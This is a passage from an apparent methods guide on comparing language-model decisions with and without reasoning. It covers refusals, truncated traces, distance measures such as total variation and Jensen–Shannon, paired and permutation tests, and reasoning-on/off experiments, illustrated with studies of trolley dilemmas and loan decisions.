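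The meaning of the bounds depends on why the answer is missing. A truncated trace would have continued if the limit had been higher, so it makes sense to ask how it would have ended. A model that refuses may have no hidden choice, and the bounds then describe what could happen if something made it choose.

### The trolley problem

A dispute about moral dilemmas shows how much non-decisions can matter. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, so it favors pulling the lever and pushing the man.

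In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) put both dilemmas to GPT-4o and to o1-mini, an early reasoning model, 1,000 times each. The trolley prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and then asked for only a yes or no and the number of deaths. They classified answers that discussed the dilemma without choosing as "Other" and counted outright refusals separately.

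| Dilemma and model | Yes | No | Other | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Trolley, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

They concluded that ChatGPT becomes more utilitarian as its logical abilities grow. Their chart leaves out refusals, which raises o1-mini's "yes" share on the footbridge from 40% to 60%. But the missing answers can't explain the whole gap between the models. Even if every unclear or refused answer from GPT-4o had been a "yes" and every one from o1-mini a "no", o1-mini's "yes" share would still be higher by about 30 points on the trolley and about 29 on the footbridge.

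Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the study in March 2026 and found that the trolley result depended on the prompt. The replication used GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, since OpenAI had retired o1-mini. After rerunning the original prompts, Himmelreich tried four versions of each, with 100 runs per model and version:

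- the original;
- the original with "No or Yes" in place of "Yes or No";
- a version that described the scenario in full, where the original only named it;
- a neutral version that asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, where the original asked "Should I?"

The table shows the share of "yes" answers to the trolley problem. Figures in brackets are the combined share of unclear answers and refusals, where it exceeded 5%.

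| Version of the prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% (69%) | 100% | 100% | 86% (14%) |
| Reversed order | 14% (72%) | 88% | 100% | 94% (6%) |
| Described | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% (6%) |
| Neutral | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The original prompt, run 100 times on GPT-4o, produced 14 "yes" answers, 17 "no" answers, 48 unclear answers and 21 refusals. The "yes" share is 14% of all runs, but 45% of the 31 runs with a clear answer. The worst-case bounds are 14%, if the other 69 runs all count as "no", and 83%, if they all count as "yes".

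Himmelreich's explanation is that GPT-4o leaned towards "yes" all along, and that asking for advice with "Should I?" triggered safety refusals that hid this. The data fit this explanation only in part. If all 69 missing answers had been "yes", the share would have been 83%, so some of the clear "no" answers must also have changed for it to reach 99% or 100%. The described version also seems to have kept the "Should I?" question, since Himmelreich reports replacing only the opening sentence, yet GPT-4o said "yes" every time, so the request for advice can't be enough on its own to cause the refusals. Naming a famous dilemma without describing it may be part of the cause.

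The neutral version also changes the question, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. On the footbridge, GPT-4o-mini answered yes in 7% of runs on the original prompt and in 92% when the question was whether pushing was permissible. GPT-4o-mini is a questionable model to rely on, though, since it also answered yes to a trolley prompt that swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". Himmelreich's main point still holds. GPT-4o's low score on the original prompt isn't evidence that a model needs reasoning to give the utilitarian answer, because GPT-4o gives that answer almost every time on two other versions.

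The models still differ in the footbridge results. GPT-4o never said yes on any version, and said no in 97% to 100% of runs. On the described version, o3-mini said yes in 71% of runs and never refused, while o3 said yes in 43% and refused in 30%. o3's yes rate is therefore at least 40 points above GPT-4o's, however the runs without a yes or no are counted. On the original prompt, o3-mini refused in 86% of runs, said no in 12% and said yes in 2%. Its yes rate without refusals could be anywhere from 2% to 88%, so that version shows very little about its choice. The models were also trained separately, so the gap on the described version could come from their training and not from the reasoning they write.

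Refusals and evasive answers were hard to tell apart. GPT-4o often apologized and said it couldn't give a straightforward answer before discussing the dilemma at length. Himmelreich coded these answers as "Other", as the earlier study had. Even so, GPT-4o's refusal rate in the rerun of the original trolley prompt was 13.7%, compared with 1.7% in the first study. Small differences in coding could account for some of this gap, so it is safer to compare refusals and "Other" answers combined.

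Timing had a large effect too. GPT-4o answered yes to the original trolley prompt in 30.3% of 1,000 runs on March 5. The same version of the model answered yes to the same prompt in 14% of 100 runs on March 14. The gap is about three and a half standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed a safety filter outside the model, but hadn't saved the `system_fingerprint`, a field in each response that identifies the server configuration. A researcher who had collected direct answers on the first date and reasoned answers on the second could have mistaken this drop for an effect of reasoning. Alternating the two conditions within one session avoids this.

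### When the prompt affects who answers

The share of missing answers can differ between conditions even within one model. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten models the materials from four experiments on how people form political opinions. The original experiments encouraged motivated reasoning (reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants) in some groups, for example by telling people they would have to justify their party loyalty.

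The models often failed to give a usable rating, and the failure rate varied by model and prompt. In the experiment on an energy law, Claude 3 Haiku failed only when the prompt encouraged party loyalty. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed most when the prompt gave no motivation. Pate and colleagues excluded a model from an analysis if more than 10% of its answers were missing in any condition. This avoids comparing averages distorted by missing answers, but it removed Claude Haiku 4.5 from every comparison with human opinions.

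Pate and colleagues reran the five non-reasoning models with a request to give their reasoning first, and got more usable answers overall. Mistral 8x7B, which had given too few usable answers in three of the four experiments, now gave enough in all four. Some of the increase may have occurred because the new prompt no longer demanded a strict answer format and a researcher read the outputs that the program couldn't parse. The two prompts produced opinions from different sets of runs, so an average based only on the answered runs would mix any change in opinion with the change in which runs were included.

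Models with built-in reasoning had more trouble. Four of the five fell short in at least two experiments, even though their limit was 2,000 tokens, compared with 1,000 for the others. In early tests, 1,000 tokens had been too few for them. Pate and colleagues describe the missing answers as models opting out, and some models did write that an AI has no opinions on such issues. But the counts don't separate these refusals from traces that ran out of tokens, and 2,000 tokens is a tight limit for a reasoning model.

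### Truncation bias

Token limits affect mostly or only the reasoning condition, because an answer of a few words almost never reaches the limit. They cut off the longest reasoning traces, and those runs may well differ from the rest. A model might write more when the case is close, or when a problem comes up late and it starts again.

Suppose a researcher runs one loan application 100 times with reasoning on, and 20 runs hit the limit. Of the other 80, 60 approve, which is 75%. If the 20 lost runs would have approved 30% of the time, they would have added 6 approvals, and the true share is 66%. With $m$ as the truncated share,

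$$\theta = (1 - m)\,\theta_{\text{finished}} + m\,\theta_{\text{truncated}} = 0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.66.$$

Excluding the truncated runs overstates the approval rate by $m(\theta_{\text{finished}} - \theta_{\text{truncated}})$, which is 9 percentage points here. If the model also approves 66% of the time when it answers directly, reasoning will seem to have raised the approval rate by 9 points even though the rate did not change.

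The possible remedies give different results in this example:

| What the researcher does with the 20 truncated runs | Reported approval share |
|---|---|
| Drops them | 75% |
| Reruns them at the same limit until they finish | 75% on average |
| Reruns only them, with a limit high enough for any trace | 73.2% on average |
| Repeats all 100 runs with that higher limit | 66% on average |
| Continues the same 20 traces to the end | 66% on average |
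| Gives them their own category | 60% approve, 20% deny, 20% truncated |
| Reports worst-case bounds | 60% to 80% |

Rerunning keeps most of the bias because it draws a new trace instead of finishing the lost one, and the new trace will probably have ordinary length and the ordinary chance of approval. Rerunning at the same limit only collects more short traces. With a higher limit, the 20 new runs end in approval 66% of the time on average, which adds about 13 approvals where the lost traces would have added 6.

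Raising the token limit for every run is the best remedy for cut-off answers when the budget allows it. Continuing the interrupted traces works equally well and costs less, but the researcher needs the full trace, which some providers hide.

**Forcing an answer** at the length limit gives every trace an answer but changes the treatment. The 20 longest traces get less reasoning than the model would have used, and they may stop just before the point that would have changed the decision. The result therefore applies to reasoning with a cap on its length. This is reasonable to study if the deployed system has the same cap, but researchers should state that the result is for capped reasoning.

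Putting cut-off answers in a separate category avoids guessing what the model would have decided, but any comparison with direct answers will then show a 20-point difference that comes entirely from the token limit. Reporting bounds on the approval rate solves this problem, but the bounds may be too wide to show whether reasoning raised or lowered the rate. Against a direct approval rate of 66%, the range of 60% to 80% allows anything from a 6-point fall to a 14-point rise.

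Using the same token limit in both conditions can still truncate one more than the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave every model 1,024 tokens, because a tight limit for ordinary models and a generous one for reasoning models would have mixed up the type of model with its settings. This was sensible because they turned reasoning off where they could. But if models write long traces in only one condition, a 1,024-token limit would truncate runs only in that condition. The limit has to be high enough that almost no run reaches it in either condition.

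### Distances with and without non-decisions

Non-decisions also affect measures of the distance between whole distributions. Jensen and colleagues calculated these distances both ways. They gave eight models 9,514 prompts, made by varying the country and wording in 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. Each model answered every prompt five times, with up to 10,000 tokens for reasoning and answer combined. In the scenarios about escalation, the options ranged from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons.

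For each pair of models, the researchers computed the Jensen–Shannon distance, which on their scale is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.83 for distributions with nothing in common. In the main version, they counted refusals and failures as two extra categories alongside the listed options. In the second version, they removed both and rescaled the remaining shares to add up to 100%. Before comparing models, they calculated the shares within each scenario and then averaged them across scenarios, giving each scenario equal weight.

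The choice made little difference in this case. The groupings of similar models changed slightly for arms control and for non-proliferation, which here means stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Only 229 of about 380,000 responses were refusals or failures, and 217 of those came from GLM-4.7. Even so, they made up less than 1% of that model's answers on escalation.

With more non-decisions the two versions can disagree completely, as two invented cases show.

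| Case | Distance with non-decisions | Distance without them |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: 50% approve, 50% deny. Reasoned: 40% approve, 40% deny, 20% refuse | 0.27 | 0 |
| Direct: 10% approve, 90% refuse. Reasoned: 10% deny, 90% refuse | 0.26 | 0.83 |

If reasoning makes a model refuse more often but doesn't change how it decides when it does answer, removing the refusals hides the only effect. If reasoning reverses every decision the model makes but 90% of runs end in refusal either way, the full distance, which includes refusals, looks modest. A reader needs the distance both with and without refusals to see what changed. The distance without refusals also requires a minimum number of answers per scenario. If each scenario has equal weight and a model answers one of them only twice in 100 runs, those two answers count as much as 100 answers to another.

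The nuclear benchmark had few non-decisions partly because its prompt told models to choose exactly one option. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice, models picked it in 40 of 136 responses, including 14 of 24 on arms control. In all 14 arms control cases, the model proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Two experts then compared each of the 40 proposals with the same model's usual answer to that prompt, and at least one of them found a match in 28 cases. Most of the forced choices were therefore close to what the model would have said freely, but a strict format can turn a conditional answer into a firm decision, and the non-decision rate does not measure this.

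### Reporting rules

The codebook should cover non-decisions too, and the study should report the number of each kind separately for direct and reasoned answers. The main result should use all runs as the denominator, with the share among clear answers and the worst-case bounds next to it. Each kind also needs a rule of its own:

| Kind | Rule |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Keep it as a category, and separate refusals flagged by the provider from refusals in the text. Report how many items the model refused in only one of the two modes. Don't follow Anthropic's advice for live products and retry on another model, because the sample would then mix two models' decisions. |
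| Evasive answer | Have people code it blind, as in the parser check. If the line between evasion and refusal is unclear, also report the two combined. |
| Malformed answer | Fix the parser first, then report what remains. Keep the raw text, and don't assign the answer to the nearest option. |
| Truncated answer | Report the token limit and the truncated share. Raise the limit and repeat the whole condition until that share is much smaller than the effect under study. Use bounds for the rest. |
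| Provider error | Send the identical request again and report the number of retries. Treat timeouts like truncation, because long traces are more likely to cause them. If many runs are still missing, report no result for that condition. |

*JudgeSense* applied a similar rule when its API budget ran out partway through a task. Sonnet had completed 44 of 260 rows and Opus 170, so the paper gives no sensitivity estimate for either model on that task.

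## Measuring how far two sets of decisions differ

Once every answer has a label, a study can compare the two sets of decisions. Suppose a lender runs a model on the same 100 loan applications twice, with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, the model approves 60, denies 30 and reaches no decision on 10. With reasoning, it approves 50, denies 45 and reaches no decision on 5. Several formulas turn this difference into a single number, but they measure different things.

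### Total variation distance

Let $P(d)$ be the share of decision $d$ among the direct answers and $Q(d)$ its share among the reasoned ones. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_d |P(d)-Q(d)| = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.10+0.15+0.05) = 0.15.$$

The sum is halved because it counts each changed decision twice, once in the category it left and once in the category it joined. A distance of 0.15 means that reasoning must have changed the decision on at least 15 of the 100 applications. The same distance also means that if a coin toss picks the mode, an observer who sees only one decision can guess the mode correctly at most 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess.

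### Kullback–Leibler divergence

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence each answer gives, on average, about which mode produced it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_d P(d)\,\ln\frac{P(d)}{Q(d)}.$$

The loan figures give 0.057 nats, the unit for natural logarithms; dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits. Evidence adds up over independent answers, so 100 answers drawn from the direct distribution would typically favor direct over reasoned answering by odds of about 300 to 1 ($e^{5.7}$). Swapping $P$ and $Q$ also gives 0.057 here, but the two values can differ greatly in other cases.

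The two directions of the divergence differ most when one set of decisions has an empty category. Suppose the model with reasoning split its answers 50/50/0, with no undecided cases. In one direction, the sum then contains the term 0.1 × ln(0.1/0), which makes the divergence infinite. This reflects the fact that a single "no decision" would prove that the answer was given without reasoning. In the other direction, the divergence is only 0.16 nats.

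A category is often empty by chance. If the model's true rate of undecided answers is 5%, 20 runs will include none 36% of the time. Adding a small count to every category keeps the divergence finite, but the result depends on the count chosen. With 100 reasoned answers split 50/50/0, adding half an answer to each category gives a divergence of 0.26 nats, and adding a hundredth of an answer gives 0.65.

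### Jensen–Shannon divergence

Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

In the example, $M$ is 55/37.5/7.5 and the divergence is about 0.014 nats, or 0.020 bits. If a coin toss picks the mode, identifying the mode takes one bit of information, and seeing one decision provides 0.020 bits on average. The divergence is always finite because $M$ is the average of the two distributions, so no share in either one can be more than twice the corresponding share in $M$. Its maximum is ln 2, which is about 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

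*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) uses Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of Kullback–Leibler divergence to find the step in a reasoning trace where a model's expected answer changes most, so that training can branch there. The researchers use forced answer completion at successive line breaks, read the probabilities of the answer's first token, and compute the divergence between neighboring points. The software returns only the 20 most probable tokens, so an unlikely token can drop off the list between two points. If it is then counted as having zero probability, Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite and that point is ranked first. Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite, so a missing token has less effect on the ranking. The researchers also give missing tokens half the smallest listed probability. Kullback–Leibler divergence can also become infinite when comparing two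 sets of decisions, if a rare category happens to be empty in one of them.

The same paper uses the fact that total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{JS}}$, with the divergence in nats, so a divergence close to zero rules out a large shift in the shares. In the loan example, the limit is 0.168 and the actual distance is 0.15.

Jensen–Shannon values look small partly because they grow roughly with the square of the shift. Halving every change in the example would halve the total variation distance but cut the divergence to about a quarter. The divergence is also more sensitive than total variation distance to changes in rare categories. Total variation distance is 0.05 whether a refusal rate rises from 1% to 6% or from 50% to 55%, but the divergence is about eight times larger for the first rise.

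The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0.12 in the example. Unlike the divergence, it obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two conditions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. It is therefore suitable for mapping several conditions, such as direct answers, short reasoning and long reasoning. Its maximum is 0.83 with natural logarithms and 1 with base-2 logarithms, so a study has to report which it used.

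### Wasserstein distance for ordered scales

The measures above treat all categories as equally far apart. On a scale from 1 to 7, moving every answer from 5 to 6 and moving every answer from 5 to 1 both give a total variation distance of 1. Wasserstein distance also counts how many steps the answers move:

$$W_1(P,Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} |F_P(i)-F_Q(i)|,$$

where $K$ is the number of positions and $F_P(i)$ is the share of answers at position $i$ or below. It gives 1 for the move from 5 to 6 and 4 for the move from 5 to 1.

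Wang and Koch (2026) used it as a secondary outcome in *Beyond Sycophancy*. Eight models rated 78 moral dilemmas from 1 (strongly prefer option A) to 7 (strongly prefer option B). Each model then saw its own previous answer with an argument for a position up to six steps away, and rated the dilemma again. The main outcome was the change in the probability of the exact position the argument supported. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that probability rose by 39 percentage points when the argument was two steps away, but hardly changed when it was four or more steps away.

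Distant arguments still had an effect, though that result alone would suggest otherwise. At four steps, the model's original answer still lost about 35 points, and the fitted Wasserstein distance kept growing until the argument was about four steps away. The model was moving to positions other than the one argued for. Wasserstein distance doesn't measure direction, so Wang and Koch separately measured how far the average rating moved towards the argument.

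Wasserstein distance requires categories with a real order. For the loan decisions, it is 0.15 when the categories are listed as approve, deny, no decision, and 0.25 when "no decision" is in the middle. Declining to decide isn't halfway between approving and denying a loan, so neither figure means much.

| Measure | Loan example | Maximum | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.15 | 1 | The usual choice for unordered categories |
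| Kullback–Leibler | 0.057 nats | None | Comparison with a fixed reference that has no empty category |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.014 nats | 0.69 nats | Rare or empty categories |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.12 | 0.83 | Comparing three or more conditions with each other |
| Wasserstein | Not suitable | Number of steps on the scale | Ordered ratings |

### Why matching totals can hide changes

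Suppose a model approves 50 of 100 applicants without reasoning and the other 50 with reasoning. Every applicant gets a different decision, but the totals are the same, so any distance between them is zero.

The running example leaves almost as much room. Totals of 60/30/10 and 50/45/5 are compatible with any number of changed decisions from 15 to 90. To find the actual number, the researcher has to match the two decisions on each application. One possible result is:

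| | Reasoned: approve | Reasoned: deny | Reasoned: no decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: approve | 44 | 14 | 2 |
| Direct: deny | 4 | 25 | 1 |
| Direct: no decision | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The decisions differ on 29 of the 100 applications, so the flip rate is 29%, almost twice the total variation distance. When each application is run several times, the flip rate is the share of applications whose majority decision differs between the two sets.

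A flip rate ignores the size of a change, so even a fall in approval probability from 51% to 49% counts as a flip. Computing a distance for each application and then averaging the distances takes size into account. Changes in opposite directions don't cancel in this average, because a distance is never negative.

Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, measured both. They gave 104 people and three AI models 100 puzzles, such as small mazes and Sudoku boards, that each had between three and eight correct solutions. Each model solved each puzzle 100 times. For each puzzle, the researchers compared how often people and models chose each correct solution. Each model's most common solution matched people's on 43% of puzzles, a flip rate of 57%. Although the flip rate was the same for all three models, the average total variation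 distance from people was 0.54 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.46 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.45 for Claude Opus 4.8.

In the same study, raising Claude's reasoning effort from low to medium spread its maze answers over more solutions but concentrated its Sudoku answers on fewer. Averaging diversity over both kinds of puzzle would understate the effect.

### Paired tests

Matching the decisions also makes it easier to detect a change in the totals. McNemar's test does this for two categories, such as "deny" and "not deny". In the table, 20 applications became denials when the model reasoned and 5 stopped being denials. If reasoning had no overall effect on denials, changes in the two directions should be about equally common. With $b$ changes one way and $c$ the other, the test statistic is

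$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(20-5)^2}{20+5} = 9.$$

The p-value, which is the probability of an imbalance at least this large if there were no overall effect, is about 0.003. Applications with the same decision in both modes don't enter the formula. When only a few decisions change, an exact calculation is safer. It treats each change as a coin toss and gives 0.004 here.

The Stuart–Maxwell test extends this to several categories:

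$$\chi^2 = \mathbf{d}^{\top} V^{-1}\, \mathbf{d}.$$

The list $\mathbf{d}$ holds the net change in every category except one, which the others determine. Here the changes are −10 for approve and +15 for deny. Each diagonal entry of the matrix $V$ is the number of applications that moved into or out of a category, 22 for approve and 25 for deny. Each off-diagonal entry is the negative of the number that moved between the two categories, −18. The test statistic is 9.07, with a p-value of 0.011. An ordinary chi-squared test on the same totals, which ignores which application each decision belongs to, gives a p-value of 0.06, so matching the decisions makes the evidence considerably stronger.

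Both paired tests measure net shift. If 50 approvals become denials and 50 denials become approvals, McNemar's statistic is zero. A study therefore has to report the flip rate alongside the test result, and it needs repeated runs to determine how many flips are due to chance.

### The sampling baseline

Two samples from an unchanged model rarely match exactly. If a model approves an application with a probability of 50%, and a researcher runs it 100 times on Monday and 100 times on Tuesday, the approval shares will differ by about 0.056 on average, and by 0.14 or more in about one pair of samples in 20. With only two possible decisions, this difference equals the total variation distance. In the running example, with shares of 60/30/10, the average distance is about 0.07 if the 100 answers in each mode are repeated runs of a single application. The observed distance of 0.15 is about twice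 this sampling baseline.

The baseline shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. It is never zero, because chance differences in either direction add to the distance. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), which studies how language models pick numbers, measured the distance between one model's choices and an even spread. The distance was 0.7075 when calculated from exact probabilities and 0.7280 when estimated from 5,000 sampled answers. The paper attributes the gap to this upward bias.

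Averaging over more applications doesn't remove the bias. With ten runs per mode and approval probabilities of 50%, the expected distance for each application is 0.18 even if reasoning has no effect on decisions, so the expected average over 1,000 applications is also 0.18. Only more runs per application will lower the bias.

Flip rates also have a baseline from random sampling alone. If a model approves an application 60% of the time, the majority decisions in two samples of five runs will disagree 43% of the time, or 26% of the time with 25 runs per sample.

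The most direct way to measure the baseline is to repeat a condition. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) runs a separate batch of queries under the same condition and calls the difference between the batches "block noise". *Open CDLM* (2026), which evaluates text generators, compares two equal-sized samples of real text for the same purpose. Equal size matters because a smaller repeat would make the baseline too large. A separate batch also captures drift over time, such as the nine-day fall in GPT-4o's "yes" answers that Himmelreich found.

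Both direct answering and reasoning should be run twice on the same cases, to give a baseline for how often two runs of the same mode disagree. Suppose direct answering approves an application half the time and reasoning always approves it. A direct run and a reasoned run disagree 50% of the time, but so do two direct runs, so comparing with the direct baseline alone would suggest that reasoning has no effect. Two reasoned runs never disagree, so the average of the two baselines is 25%. When there are only two possible decisions, the flip rate between a direct run and a reasoned run minus that average equals $(p_D-p_R)^2$, where $p_D$ and $p_R$ are the approval probabilities with direct and reasoned answers. In this example the result is 0.25, the square of the 0.5 difference in approval probability.

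### A permutation test

A permutation test shows how often chance alone would produce a distance as large as the observed one. Suppose again that the shares 60/30/10 and 50/45/5 come from running one application 100 times in each mode.

1. Compute the observed distance, 0.15.
2. Pool all 200 decisions and remove the labels "direct" and "reasoned".
3. Shuffle the decisions and deal them into two groups of 100.
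4. Compute the distance between the two groups.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say 9,999.
6. Count how many shuffled distances are at least 0.15, add one, and divide by 10,000.

The result is the p-value, here about 0.06. If reasoning had no effect, a distance of 0.15 or more would occur about once in 17 studies of this size. Adding one counts the observed arrangement among the possible ones. With $B$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$. It occurs when no shuffle matches the observed distance, which does not mean that the probability of such a distance is zero.

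The test assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the mode makes no difference, every assignment of labels to answers is equally likely. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) use the same procedure on free text in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. They score how similar the answers are in meaning, then shuffle the answers and recompute the scores. Shuffling the scores instead would be a mistake, because scores that share an answer are not independent.

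With many applications and several runs of each, the labels should be shuffled only within each application, because otherwise the test mixes easy cases with hard ones. If the statistic is the distance within each application, averaged over all applications, the test can detect changes that go in opposite directions on different applications. The average of this statistic over the shuffles also provides a sampling baseline without extra computation.

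A p-value depends on the number of runs as well as the size of the difference. If the same shares came from 400 runs in each mode, the distance would still be 0.15, but the p-value would be far below 0.001. For this reason, *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) compares effect sizes rather than p-values between sets of room layouts that contain different numbers of rooms, and gives an interval for each comparison.

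### A bootstrap over applications

A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary with a different set of applications. The researcher draws 100 applications at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each application keeps all its direct and reasoned answers. The researcher recomputes the result, repeats the procedure several thousand times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the values. For the 15-point rise in denials in the matched table, this gives an interval of roughly 6 to 24 points.

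Resampling single answers would usually make the interval too narrow. If a model runs 100 times on each of 100 applications, the study has 10,000 answers but only 100 applications, and more runs would not show how the model would treat a new applicant. In Wang and colleagues' study, the average distance between GPT and Claude was 0.36. Resampling puzzles gave an interval of 0.32 to 0.41, while resampling answers gave 0.36 to 0.38. Resampling both gave 0.32 to 0.41 again, so nearly all the uncertainty came from the choice of puzzles. The interval from resampling answers also lies almost entirely above the estimate, probably because resampling adds noise, which increases distances.

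### Many comparisons

If reasoning never has any effect, testing 20 models at the usual threshold of 0.05 will still produce one significant result on average. The Bonferroni correction reduces such false positives by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Rauba and colleagues tested whether adding each of eight roles, such as "doctor" or "comedian", to a healthcare prompt changed the answers of nine models. Of the 72 tests, 18 had p-values below 0.05 before correction. The Bonferroni threshold would be about 0.0007. Only two results, both for the comedian role, had p-values below 0.001, so at most two of the 18 would remain significant.

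Holm's method gives the same protection against any false positive as the Bonferroni correction and never finds fewer effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Wang and colleagues applied it to 320 permutation tests of whether changes in a puzzle's presentation altered the choice of solution, so the smallest p-value had to be below 0.00016. They used 10,000 shuffles, which can give a p-value as low as 0.0001. With 5,000 shuffles the minimum would have been 0.0002, and no effect, however large, could have been significant.

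The Benjamini–Hochberg method is a less strict option for studies that run many tests and can tolerate a few false positives. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. *What Color Is the Text?* (2025) uses it for permutation tests in 64 conditions.

### Testing the claim that reasoning makes no difference

A non-significant result may mean only that the study was too small. Suppose reasoning lowers a model's approval rate by 5 percentage points, and 20% of applications get different decisions with and without reasoning. With 100 applications, McNemar's test would detect the drop only about one time in five.

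The test by Rauba and colleagues has the same limit. They note that a non-significant result means only that their similarity measure detected no shift, not that the two distributions are identical. Yet they summarize another experiment by saying that most models "align" with GPT-4, because only two differed significantly from it. With more samples, the differences for other models might also have been significant.

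An equivalence test checks whether a difference is too small to matter. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, such as 5 percentage points in the approval rate. A standard significance test starts by assuming there is no difference, but an equivalence test assumes the true difference is at least as large as the margin, in either direction. The researcher can reject that assumption if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5 points.

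Suppose the model approves 50 of 100 applications in each mode, with 10 decisions changing each way. The difference in approval rates is zero and McNemar's p-value is 1, but the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −7.4 to +7.4 points, which is too wide to show equivalence. With 400 applications and the same proportions, the interval is about −3.7 to +3.7 points, which is narrow enough.

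Even then, the claim covers only the approval rate, because one applicant in five still got a different decision. Someone who claims that reasoning makes no difference to individual decisions has to set a margin for the change per application. This change can be measured by the flip rate between single runs in the two modes minus the average of the two baselines. Bootstrapping over applications gives its upper confidence limit. The margin has to be small because the measure averages squared shifts. A value of 0.01 corresponds to a typical shift of 10 percentage points in an applicant's chance of approval.

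## Experiments that switch reasoning off and on in the same model

To test whether reasoning changes a model's decisions, researchers can give the model the same items twice, first with reasoning off and then with it on. The weights stay the same, so training can't explain a difference between the two sets of answers, as it could when Himmelreich compared GPT-4o with o3.

Comparing the same models with reasoning on and off matters because differences between models can be mistaken for an effect of reasoning. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients were identical except that Patient B had a past habit, such as smoking, that can damage the kidneys. The models could also choose to decide at random. They picked Patient A in 9.4% of answers with reasoning on and 24.7% with it off. But only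 seven of the models ran in both modes, and the group without reasoning included Llama 4 Scout, which almost always picked Patient A. The seven models that ran in both modes showed a much smaller gap, deciding at random 88.0% of the time with reasoning and 81.5% without.

### What else changes with the switch

"Off" doesn't always mean no reasoning, and "on" can mean very different amounts of it. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared five models using these settings:

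| Model | Off | On | Average reasoning tokens per call when on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No thinking setting | Budget of 1,024 tokens | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | Effort "none" | Effort "medium" | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Level "minimal" | Level "low" | 532 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Disabled | Enabled | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Disabled | Enabled | 2,639 |

Gemini 3 Flash can still reason a little at "minimal", so Madur compared a very small amount of reasoning with a somewhat larger one for that model. Claude's 33 tokens amount to only a sentence or two, so if its decisions hardly change in this test, that is weak evidence about what longer reasoning would do. Qwen3.5 used 80 times as many tokens. GPT-5.5 returned a summary of its reasoning for only 200 of roughly 300 calls, so it may have skipped reasoning on the others.

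Sampling settings can also differ between direct and reasoned answers. Anthropic didn't allow a temperature of zero with the thinking setting Madur used, so a researcher who ran direct answers at zero and reasoned answers at the default would change two things at once. Madur used the default for Claude and GPT-5.5 and zero for the other three models. This keeps the comparison within each model fair, but the amount of random variation isn't comparable across models.

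A change in answer format is easier to miss. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, tested a Korean business assistant that reads a company policy and picks one of seven actions, such as answering, calling a tool, refusing or escalating to a person. In their first run on policies the model hadn't seen, one version wrote its action as a JSON object and was right 85.3% of the time. Another version gave its action as a single token and was right 70.7% of the time. The JSON format seemed to be worth about 15 points. But the JSON version had also reasoned first and the other hadn't, so the researchers ran all four combinations:

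| | Single token | JSON object |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| Reasoning on | 88.0% | 85.3% |

The whole gap came from reasoning. With reasoning off, the format made no detectable difference. With reasoning on, the two formats used different reasoning prompts, so the remaining 2.7 points could be due to the format or the prompt. Han and colleagues tried to separate the two by keeping one reasoning trace fixed and changing only the output format, but the format instruction also changed the reasoning.

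### One hundred moral scenarios

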